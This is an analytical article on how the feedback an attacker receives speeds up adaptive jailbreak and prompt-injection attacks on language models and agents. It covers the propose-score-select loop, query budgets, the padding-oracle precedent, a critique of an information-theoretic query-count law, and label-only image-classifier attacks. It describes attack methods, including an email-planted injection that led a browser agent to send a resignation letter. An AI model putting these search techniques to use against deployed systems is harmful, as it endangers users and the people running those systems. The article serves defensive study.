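# How feedback helps attackers find jailbreaks and prompt injections, and how defenders can limit it

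## The attack loop and the signals that feed it

A large language model produces text in response to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and companies that build products on them add their own instructions, usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types. Attackers try to get around both the training and the instructions, but they seldom succeed on the first attempt. They send an input, look at the result, change the input and send it again, so what a system reveals about each attempt affects how many attempts they need. Feedback is anything an attacker learns about the result of an attempt, and a success signal is feedback that shows whether the attempt worked.

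### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its rules forbid. For example, if a homework tutor has a rule against giving final answers, a pupil jailbreaks it by finding a phrasing that makes it give one. Developers worry about jailbreaks that work the same way but produce more harmful content. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained to test its own products, lists self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks.

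A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text as the user. For example, a user might enter a sentence that makes a translation app write a limerick instead of translating the sentence. In an indirect injection, the text is in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) gives a harmless example, in which the planted text makes the model answer in a different language.

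The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are used inconsistently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", while Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, use "direct prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people keep confusing the two. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who attacked twelve published defences and broke most of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*, offer a workable distinction. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a bad actor works against the user, for example to steal private data or delete files. The two kinds of attacker also get different feedback. A jailbreaker can read the model's reply, but someone who has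 planted text in a web page usually sees neither the conversation nor the reply and has to infer the result indirectly.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by browsing, sending email or editing files. To arrange a lunch, it might read a calendar, look up a restaurant and book a table. The result of each step goes into the model's input before the next step, and that result can include text written by other people. According to NIST, instructions and data do not reach the model through separate channels, so the model can treat an instruction hidden in the data as a real one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on a browser agent in which the attacker put an email containing such an instruction in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent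 read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

### Propose, score, select, update

Researchers have often tested defences with static attacks, which they fix in advance. Bayoumi and colleagues treat this as the special case of an attacker with a query budget of one, meaning one attempt sent to the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the input based on the target's defence or its responses. Nasr and colleagues argue that most adaptive attacks follow the same four steps, whatever methods they use.

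The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs and scores them, normally by running each one against the target and measuring how well it worked. The attacker then keeps the promising candidates, drops the rest, and updates whatever produces new ones (the wording, the pool of past attempts, or the weights of an attacking model) before repeating the loop.

In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran for more than 500 people, competitors carried out the attack loop by hand. Each competitor wrote a text, and the organisers' system inserted it into the result of one of an agent's tool calls. The competitor could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, and at the end the system reported whether the text had tricked the agent. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people trimmed successful ones, checking each time that they still worked. In one automated version of the loop, an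 attacking model did much the same for five rounds at a time, reading the target's output and a numerical score before proposing each new attack.

Of the four steps, only scoring needs the target. An attacker can propose, select and update on their own computers, where the defender can't observe these steps, so a defender who wants to slow the loop by limiting feedback has to do it at the scoring step.

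An attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal) means little without the number of attempts allowed, because the attacker can repeat the loop for as long as they like. An input that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent tries, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker for testing agents, therefore reports its success rates as a function of the budget.

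What the scoring step can draw on depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues define three levels:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an openly released model is in this position.
- Black-box with logits: the attacker can only send inputs, but each response comes with the scores the model gave to possible next words. Logits are the raw form of these scores and log-probabilities a rescaled form.
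- Black-box, generation only: the attacker sees the final output and nothing else.

At all three levels, they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken. They explicitly did not ask how hard it is to break, which is what feedback mostly affects.

The levels are also rather coarse. NIST notes that query access differs in "the richness of the returned generation", and two black-box attackers can see very different things. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained gets a limited number of queries, but after a query it sometimes sees the target's whole run and often the token likelihoods too. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defending agent against each other and shows the attacker the agent's public actions, but never its private instructions or reasoning.

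### Three uses of feedback

The simplest use of feedback is to identify which attempt worked. Without a success signal, an attacker who sends a thousand variants may succeed but not know which one did it, and so can't repeat it. A yes or no for each attempt is enough. Knowing which input worked is more useful if it also works on other queries or models. NIST distinguishes universal attacks, which work across a range of separate queries, from transferable ones, which also work on models other than the one the attacker found them on. Many inputs are neither. Bayoumi and colleagues collected attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed each once against a Llama model behind the same defence (both are small, openly released models). Only 7% worked. A single replay probably understates the transfer rate somewhat, since the models' outputs are partly random, but the result hardly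 suggests that these attacks transfer broadly.

Feedback from failed attempts can also help the attacker decide what to try next. An agent may have opened the planted message but stopped just before acting on it, which suggests a different revision than if it had never opened the message. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an attacking system that keeps a memory across cases of both successful and failed attempts, with an analysis of what went wrong in each failure.

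To measure how much revision helps, Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts, in which the attacker could see earlier results. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, especially as the number of queries grew. Both conditions counted a case as a success if any attempt worked, so the gap comes from what the attacker did between attempts. Some of the gap may come from the attacker remembering what it had already tried, which requires no feedback from the target.

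In principle, feedback cannot harm an attacker who is good enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of interactions, feedback can only widen the set of strategies open to an attacker, who can always ignore it. Actual attackers do not ignore it, so some defences send false signals to the attacker's judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

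An attacker can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. NIST observes that an attacker with a good enough classifier of harmful output can train a model to write jailbreaks this way with only query access. The verdict can contain very little information. Zhang and colleagues give their attacker a reward of 1 for a confirmed success and 0.05 for a failure in which its attempts had the right format, so nearly everything it learns from the reward comes from a final yes or no.

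Notes from one session mostly concern one target, whereas a trained attacker can use what it has learned against others. Wallace and colleagues report that theirs also worked against models and environments that were not part of its training. But this training takes many attempts, and if successes are rare, most attempts earn the same low reward and the attacker learns little from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their attacker on recorded successes before letting it learn by trial and error.

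### Kinds of signal

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats everything the attacker observes as a single signal and defines leakage per query as the information, in bits, that one response gives about what the attacker wants to know. This measure puts different disclosures on one scale. The experiments compare answer text alone with answer text plus log-probabilities, the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), or both. A defender deciding what to show also needs to know what a signal consists of, when it arrives and how far an attacker can trust it.

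The least informative feedback is a yes or no. Nasr and colleagues found it a poor guide for their search program because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which leaves the search close to random. A graded score does make that distinction, and it can come from log-probabilities or from a detector's confidence that an input is an attack. More numbers do not always help, though. Nasr and colleagues judged log-probabilities not useful in the same search, and instead passed the target's text output to a separate critic model, which scored it from 1 to 10. An attacker who receives only text can therefore still produce a graded score, so removing the numbers from an interface does not necessarily prevent attackers from getting one.

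Explanations include refusals that give a reason, error messages and reasoning traces. OpenAI lets its attacking model read the full reasoning and actions of the agent under test, which OpenAI calls richer feedback than "a single pass/fail signal". It does not disclose those reasoning traces to outside users.

Agents also take visible actions, such as opening a page or sending a message. An action is often what the attacker wanted, so it can be both a success signal and a clue. It can also mislead an observer, because an agent may complete a purchase correctly and leak a one-time passcode while doing so. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the user's task and the attack separately.

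Delayed feedback mainly affects indirect injection. An attacker who prompts a chatbot directly sees its reply in seconds, but a planted email does nothing until a user's agent reads it, and the harm may come many steps later. OpenAI reports attacks that unfolded over tens or even hundreds of steps, and describes the success signals for such goals as "sparse and delayed". This delay gives the attacker time for fewer revisions per week and makes it harder to tell which part of an attempt made the difference.

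Chance alone makes the signal less reliable. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated an adaptive attack on 100 test behaviours with a new random seed, the totals were identical, but about a quarter of the individual behaviours changed from success to failure or back. An attacker can also end up optimising the score instead of the goal. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned that repeating a string many times made the target more likely to echo it, which earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about the defence.

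### A precedent: the padding oracle

This problem is older than language models. Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed how a server's error replies could let an attacker read encrypted messages without the key. The sender encrypted each message in fixed-size blocks, commonly 8 bytes, and filled up the last block with padding in a set pattern: one byte with the value 1, two bytes with the value 2, and so on. After decrypting a message, the server checked the padding and returned an error if it was wrong. In this scheme, cipher block chaining (CBC), the server also combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. An attacker can therefore put their own block in front of an intercepted one and change the decrypted result in a controlled way without knowing what it is. The attacker varies the last byte of the added block until the server accepts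 the padding. The result then almost certainly ends in 1, and simple arithmetic gives the last byte of the original block. This takes 128 tries on average. The attacker next aims for an ending of two 2s to get the byte before, and so on through the block. This takes about 1,024 tries in all, compared with around 2^63 to guess all 8 bytes at once.

Every reply here is a yes or no, the same kind of signal that gave Nasr and colleagues' search almost no guidance. A yes or no helps an attacker far more when it is about partial progress than when it is about final success. The padding check let the attacker split the secret into bytes and test each separately, while a verdict on a jailbreak usually covers the whole goal at once.

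Hiding the reply from attackers proved difficult. WTLS, a protocol for mobile phones, sent its decryption warnings unencrypted and generally kept the session open, so an attacker could read each warning and guess again. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, ended the session at the first padding error, so an attacker guessing a last byte had one chance in 256 before losing the connection. IPSEC, used for encrypting network traffic, discarded the bad message without replying and logged the error, but Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still get one bit of information from the lack of activity. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), a note from the makers of a widely used encryption library, calls it "a bad idea" that TLS 1.0 had separate error codes for bad padding and for a failed integrity check. TLS encrypted those codes, but an attacker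 who could read the server's error log could still tell which error had occurred. The time a server took to reply could also reveal this, and Ramzan (2003), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, a mailing-list post, advised care with the timing of replies as well as with error handling. Vaudenay proposed changing the order of the checks. If the server verifies that a message is authentic before it looks at the padding, it rejects every altered message at the first check, and its reply no longer depends on the padding.

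## How much a signal shortens the search: the mathematics

### Repetition without feedback

An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still succeed by making more of them. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01 and N = 100, this is the 63% given earlier. The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to keep the probability of failing altogether to ε, which is roughly N = ln(1/ε)/p, where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 0.01, a 50% chance of success takes 69 attempts, a 99% chance takes 459 and a 99.9% chance takes 688, so each tenfold cut in the risk of failure adds only about 229 attempts. Halving p roughly doubles these numbers.

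These numbers are the baseline for an attacker without feedback. A signal's value is the number of attempts it saves relative to that baseline.

Success rates of around 1% are realistic for prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per model ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. At those rates, an attacker repeating attempts blindly would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts on the most robust model and 8 on the least robust. But the competitors could see the whole conversation and revise their attacks, so an attacker without feedback would presumably do worse.

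Real attempts are not perfectly independent, though they can come close. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tested injections on openly released models, reports an 86.1% chance that a model obeys an injection at least once in three attempts and a 99.6% chance in ten. If the attacker resends the same prompt, the chance in ten attempts is 93.6%, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. The uncertainty ranges for the two ten-attempt figures overlap.

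A single p is more misleading when the requests differ. Suppose half the requests in a test set succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them, not the 63% expected if every request had a 1% success rate, and can never get past 50%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar split after sampling many variations of each harmful request. A large share of the requests never succeeded in 100 draws, while others succeeded nearly every time.

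*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how success rates differ between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have success rates near zero. With α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law and fits a different distribution of success rates. In both models, average success rises more slowly than the formula with a single p predicts.

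The value of p also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a model graded the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

### A search through a million candidates

Feedback can let an attacker rule out many candidates at once. Suppose exactly one of 2^20 (1,048,576) possible inputs works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If each reply shows only whether the whole input worked, the attacker must try them one at a time, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average.

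Suppose that each input has four parts with 32 options each, which again makes 2^20 combinations, and that the system confirms each part separately. Finding the right option for one part takes 16.5 attempts on average, so finding all four takes 66. The padding oracle let attackers recover a secret in the same way, one byte at a time. If each reply reported on all four parts at once, the attacker could test them in parallel and would need about 26 attempts on average.

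The best yes-or-no signal rules out half of the remaining candidates with each reply, so twenty replies narrow 2^20 candidates to one.

Measuring these signals in bits lets us compare them. A reply that had probability q of occurring gives log2(1/q) bits of information, so a reply that halves the candidates gives exactly 1 bit. When the attacker tests one input out of 2^20, a yes would give 20 bits, but the chance of a yes is about one in a million, and a no gives almost nothing. The first query therefore gives about 0.00002 bits on average, some 50,000 times less than the halving signal. Later guesses give slightly more because fewer candidates remain. The whole search always requires 20 bits, so for each kind of signal the average per query is 20 bits divided by the number of queries.

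| What each reply confirms | Average queries | Average bits per query |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | about 524,000 | 0.00004 |
| Two parts together | 1,025 | 0.02 |
| One part | 66 | 0.3 |
| Which half of the remaining candidates | 20 | 1 |

Every reply in the table is a yes or no, but the search takes much longer when the system confirms larger pieces of the input. Confirming pairs instead of single parts makes the search about 15 times longer, and confirming only the whole input makes it about 500 times longer than confirming pairs.

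*KeyPooling* (2026) analyses a real system with this structure. Relay services pass customers' requests on to model providers, and those customers may end up sharing a prompt cache, which stores recently processed prompts. If the service reports exactly how much of a new prompt matches a stored one, an attacker guessing someone else's prompt can tell when each next token (a word or piece of a word) is correct. If the service rounds the match down to whole blocks of g tokens, a single correct token is visible at only about one position in g, and elsewhere the attacker has to guess several tokens together. Rounding helps less if the attacker already knows the text that comes next, because they can add it to the guess until the match reaches the end of a block.

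Jailbreaks rarely offer this kind of part-by-part confirmation, so search methods look for a substitute, such as a graded score.

### Mutual information

Replies from a language model are usually noisier than the ones in this example, and they can hint at an answer without settling it. Mutual information measures how much a noisy signal reveals on average. Let T be what the attacker wants to know and Z what one reply shows. The uncertainty about T before the reply is its entropy, H(T), which is 20 bits for 2^20 equally likely candidates and 1 bit for a yes-or-no property with even odds. The average uncertainty that remains after the reply is H(T|Z). The mutual information is the difference:

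I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

The information a reply gives about T is zero if the reply is unrelated to T, however long the reply is, and it can never exceed H(T), the entropy of T. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, such as whether a system prompt mentions a discount code, a reply that points to the right answer 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits. At 60% it gives 0.03 bits, and at 50% it gives none.

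### The law that Kaneko and Baldwin propose

Kaneko and Baldwin use mutual information as their measure of leakage per query and state a law for the number of queries an attacker needs:

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the error rate the attacker will tolerate and I is the largest leakage from any single input. If the law is right, doubling the leakage halves the minimum number of queries, while lowering the tolerated error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles that minimum. The paper presents this minimum as a limit that no attacker can beat, even one who adapts each query to the earlier replies.

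The researchers tested the law on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacker had three tasks. The first was to extract a hidden system prompt, which counted as a success if the extracted text closely matched the original. The second was jailbreaking, where a moderation classifier decided whether the response was harmful. The third was to recover Wikibooks pages that the researchers had made the model unlearn. The attacker could send at most 2,000 queries in each of four disclosure settings (answer text alone, with log-probabilities, with reasoning traces, or with both).

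Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage by training a neural network to detect the statistical link between the signal and the success label. They plotted queries against leakage on logarithmic scales, where the law predicts a straight line with slope −1. For two adaptive methods, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −0.97 and −1.03. For a non-adaptive method, which only paraphrased the request until a version worked, they lay between −0.32 and 0.26. Kaneko and Baldwin describe all the adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one DeepSeek-R1 task. With about twenty tests, one such value is likely by chance.

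According to the paper, an attacker needs about a thousand queries if they see only the model's answers, about a hundred if they also see log-probabilities, and a few dozen if they see the full reasoning trace.

Others have started to rely on the law. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from models, uses it to judge its attack's efficiency. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the authors' university, recommends it for deciding how much a service can reveal under a given rate limit. A defender who uses it this way needs the law to give a true minimum for the number of queries an attack takes.

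### A counterexample

The law does not give a true minimum. Suppose the attacker wants to know a yes-or-no property with even odds, and the first reply reveals it exactly. Then I is 1 bit, and one query is enough for an error rate of zero. At ε = 0.001, however, the law gives log2(1000)/1, or about 10 queries, and it gives more for smaller ε.

The law also fails for noisy replies. The table compares its figures with those for an attacker who asks the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, gets independent replies and takes the majority answer, again at ε = 0.001. The last column gives a minimum that does hold, explained below.

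| Each reply is right | Bits per reply | Claimed minimum | Majority vote needs | Valid minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.03 | 344 | about 235 | 35 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| always | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, a simple attacker needs fewer queries than the law's minimum. In the first row, a defender who relied on the law and capped queries at 300 would expect to be safe, but the attacker would have the answer after 235.

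For a yes-or-no property with even odds, the formula gives a sufficient number of queries rather than a minimum, so a good attacker may need fewer. In this case, I equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two distributions here are the replies when the answer is yes and the replies when it is no. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proves that log2(1/ε)/I independent replies are enough to tell them apart with error at most ε.

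For weak signals, the claimed minimum is at least about the right size. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the number of samples needed, up to constant factors, in terms of closely related divergences. In the 60% row, the claimed minimum is about 1.5 times what the attacker needs, but in the last row it is ten times too high.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty. Write h(ε) for the most uncertainty that can remain when the attacker guesses wrong with probability ε. After N replies that each leak at most I bits, at least H(T) − N·I bits of uncertainty remain, so H(T) − N·I ≤ h(ε). Rearranged, this is

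N·I ≥ H(T) − h(ε)

Kaneko and Baldwin then say that h(ε) is smaller than log2(1/ε) and conclude that N·I ≥ log2(1/ε), which does not follow. Replacing h(ε) with log2(1/ε) gives only N·I ≥ H(T) − log2(1/ε). For a yes-or-no property at ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 1 − 10 = −9, so every attacker satisfies the inequality.

The valid minimum in the table uses the correct form of Fano's inequality for two equally likely answers. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives this form separately because the usual simplification is useless in that case. Under this form, N·I must be at least 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) is now ε log2(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log2(1/(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.001, N·I must therefore be at least 0.99 bits. The valid minimum is safe but rather loose, as the first row shows.

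The proof has a second gap, in how it treats adaptive attackers. It measures the leakage of each input before the attacker has learned anything, and assumes that no later reply can leak more. But what an attacker has already learned can make later queries far more informative. For example, suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions about a 100-bit secret, but only when the query includes the right one of 1,000 passcodes. At the start, any query leaks about 0.012 bits on average, because the passcode is almost certainly wrong. At that rate, learning the passcode and the secret (about 110 bits in all) would take nearly 9,000 queries. But the attacker actually needs only about 600, because after about 500 guesses they find the passcode, and each reply then leaks a full bit. Scarlett and Cevher warn that the bound for adaptive queries needs care, since the odds that apply at the start may no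 longer hold after some replies. A valid version would use the largest leakage over every state of knowledge the attacker could reach.

Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an attacker can match their minimum with a sequential test, which keeps a running tally of the evidence and stops when it is strong enough. But such a test can need fewer replies than the law's minimum. If replies are right 90% of the time, the attacker can stop once one answer leads by four, which takes five replies on average, rather than the claimed minimum of 19, and leaves an error rate below 0.001. The two results appear to agree only because the appendix redefines I as the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a typical reply favours the true answer over the false one. In this example that ratio is about 2.5 bits, whereas the mutual information is 0.53 bits and could not exceed 1.

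### What holds for larger secrets

For K equally likely alternatives, Fano's inequality does give a useful minimum:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I

Kaneko and Baldwin derive this version correctly, assuming the replies are independent once T is fixed. The search through 2^20 candidates with a one-bit signal takes 20 queries. This version gives 19 at ε = 0.001, and their simpler formula gives 10.

The simpler formula follows from this one only when K, the number of equally likely alternatives, is large enough. At ε = 0.001, K must be at least about 2,000. A hidden system prompt has far more possible wordings than that, so the simpler formula probably holds for prompt extraction, but it understates how long the search takes because it leaves out the length of the secret. When K is larger, the length of the search depends much more on the size of what the attacker has to learn than on the accuracy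 they want.

An attacker may not need the exact secret, however. In the extraction experiments, text about 80% similar to the original counted as a success. For such cases, Scarlett and Cevher give a form of the inequality that divides K by the largest number of alternatives a single answer can cover. If every answer covers 1,024 of the 2^20 candidates, the attacker has to learn roughly 10 bits instead of 20.

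### Inferring a secret and finding a working input

All these minimums apply to an attacker who succeeds by inferring something, such as the wording of a system prompt, and who can learn about it only through the replies. In a jailbreak or an injection, the attacker instead wants an input that works. Kaneko and Baldwin treat both as the same problem. In their theorem, T is a fixed hidden property that the attacker tries to guess, while in their experiments it is a label for whether a particular attempt succeeded.

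Knowing T is not enough to find a jailbreak. One reply may show with certainty that a prompt failed, which gives the attacker the correct label but no working prompt.

An attacker can also succeed without learning anything from the replies. If the replies leak nothing, I is zero and the law's minimum is infinite, but an attacker who repeats an attempt with p = 0.01 still has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. This is possible because the attacker can submit many answers and only one has to be right. An attacker who can send 1,024 different candidates from the list of 2^20 needs only about 10 bits of information beforehand, and one who can send the whole list needs none.

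Under the repetition formula, the number of blind attempts already grows with log(1/ε). At p = 0.01, reducing the risk of failure to one in a million takes 1,375 attempts, nowhere near a million. This also undermines Kaneko and Baldwin's claim that an attacker needs about 1/ε queries when the replies leak almost nothing, and that any fixed amount of leakage reduces this to the order of log(1/ε). Feedback can raise p from one attempt to the next, but neither formula describes how quickly that happens.

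### What the measurements still show

The query counts do not depend on the theorem. In these experiments, adaptive attackers needed far fewer queries when they could see log-probabilities or reasoning traces, while an attacker who ignored the extra information did not benefit from it. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the paper describes it in one place as roughly tenfold when both signals are visible and in another as a fall from thousands of queries to tens. "Thousands" is hard to interpret because runs were capped at 2,000 queries, and it is unknown how many queries a run that reached the cap would have needed.

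Part of the gap probably comes from how the methods work. One of the two adaptive methods needs to know how likely the target is to begin its response with an acceptance or a refusal. It can read this probability directly from log-probabilities, but with text alone it has to estimate it from repeated samples. The reduction therefore partly reflects the extra work of making that estimate. This also helps explain why Nasr and colleagues, who used a different search, did not find log-probabilities useful.

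In the reasoning-trace condition, the researchers got traces from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models by asking them to think step by step. That request can change how a model answers as well as what the attacker sees. A cleaner test would have the model reason in both conditions and hide the trace in one.

The leakage estimates are weaker evidence than the query counts. In the jailbreak task, a classifier decided from the response whether the attempt had succeeded. An attacker who has the full response can run the same classifier, so the response already determines the success label. Log-probabilities and traces can't add information about that label, and the true mutual information should be the same in all four settings. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that these signals raise leakage by about 0.5 bits per query. Their estimates may instead reflect how easily the neural network could recognise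 success from each signal. Kaneko and Baldwin also advise keeping leakage below one bit per query, but this doesn't restrict jailbreak leakage because a yes-or-no label can never leak more than one bit.

MBZUAI calls the estimates conservative because the method tends to underestimate the leakage. This error is unsafe for defenders, because if the true leakage is higher than the estimate, the attack needs fewer queries than the formula suggests.

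Differences in success rate may partly explain the near-perfect slopes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the entropy of its success label rises almost in proportion to p when p is small, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. Settings in which attacks succeed more often would therefore show both higher "leakage" and fewer queries, even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. For success rates between 0.1% and 3%, this alone would give a slope of about −1.2. It does not explain the flat slopes of the non-adaptive attacks, so the adaptive attackers were probably using what they saw.

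Kaneko and Baldwin also varied the randomness of the models' output and found that less random settings had lower estimated leakage and more queries. The repetition formula suggests another reason for the extra queries. When a model gives nearly the same reply each time, resending a prompt is not an independent attempt, so the attacker gains less from it.

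## Search methods and the signal each one needs

Attackers who revise an input step by step are solving a black-box optimisation problem. They look for an input x that makes a function f(x) as large as possible, and they can learn about f only by evaluating it at inputs they choose. For jailbreaks, *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), for example, defines f(x) as the average score that a judge gives to the target's responses to x. Every evaluation takes at least one query, so the number of queries an attack needs depends on how much information each reply contains and how well the search method uses it. Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers years before they studied it in chatbots.

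### Estimating a gradient from scores

An image classifier gives an image a label, such as "bagel", and often a probability for every possible label. An adversarial example is an image with changes, often too small to notice, that make the classifier give it a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the probabilities directly.

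Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, showed how to estimate the gradient from the scores alone. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses the values of a function but not its derivatives. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and queries the classifier, then lowers it slightly and queries again. If h is the size of the change and e_i stands for changing only value i, the slope for that value is roughly

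(f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Estimating a full gradient takes many queries for large images. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore updated only 128 values at a time and started with a coarse pattern of changes. When any wrong label counted as a success, they succeeded on 88.9% of images with at most about 384,000 queries each.

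A harder, targeted attack made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano. The classifier initially gave "grand piano" a probability of 0.0006%, and the first success took nearly 4 million queries. For most of that search, an attacker who saw only the top label would presumably have seen "bagel" every time, while the score showed whether the probability of "grand piano" had risen slightly.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made the estimate with far fewer queries. They changed all the pixels at once in random directions, then averaged the directions, giving more weight to those that produced higher scores. They also tested attacks on classifiers that reveal less. The attacks in the table are all targeted attacks on Inception-v3. The last column shows the cost at $2.40 per thousand predictions, a price Ilyas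 and colleagues quote for a commercial classifier.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Ilyas and colleagues needed about 230 times as many queries to fool an image classifier when it returned only a label instead of scores, but they succeeded almost as often. They sent many copies of each candidate image with random noise added, and used the share that got the label they wanted as a graded score. The exact increase in queries depends on their methods, since they used different algorithms for scores and labels and tested the label-only attack on 100 images instead of 1,000.

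### Walking along the decision boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already introduced a different attack that uses only labels, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong, such as random noise. At each step, the attacker proposes a small random change that brings the image closer to the original, and keeps the change if the label is still wrong. The image moves along the decision boundary, which separates images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, until it looks like the original.

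The method adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side of the boundary. Each yes-or-no answer then provides close to one bit of information, the maximum possible, because both answers are about equally likely.

In a test on one classifier, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image when run until it stopped improving. A strong gradient attack ran the model 16,000 times and computed 16,000 gradients. The Boundary Attack's changes were about as small as those from gradient attacks, so lacking gradients mainly meant that it needed more queries. In one targeted example, though, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce an image that people clearly recognised as a cat and the classifier still labelled a dalmatian.

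Brendel and colleagues also tested the Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, which had seemed to cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The attack still worked, with input changes about as large as those needed on undefended networks, because the defence had hidden the gradients without removing the underlying weakness.

The Boundary Attack learns little from a step that fails, because it simply discards it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures too. From a point on the boundary, their method tries B small random changes u_1 to u_B, each scaled by a small number δ, and computes

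(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

where φ is +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right again. This average points roughly along the gradient, away from the correct label. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a wrongly and a correctly labelled image, and starts again.

In one comparison with a strict limit on the change to any pixel, this method succeeded on about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack, which also used only labels, needed 20,000 to do as well. A query limit based on the 2017 results would have been far too high two years later. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries further by comparing two directions at the same approximate distance, without finding exactly where either one crosses the boundary.

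### Where the analogy with language models fails

An attack on a language model follows the same general pattern of proposing changes and keeping those that score better. But the step-by-step methods used to attack images rely on properties that text does not have.

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change text by replacing whole tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^125 possible strings of 25 tokens. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token.

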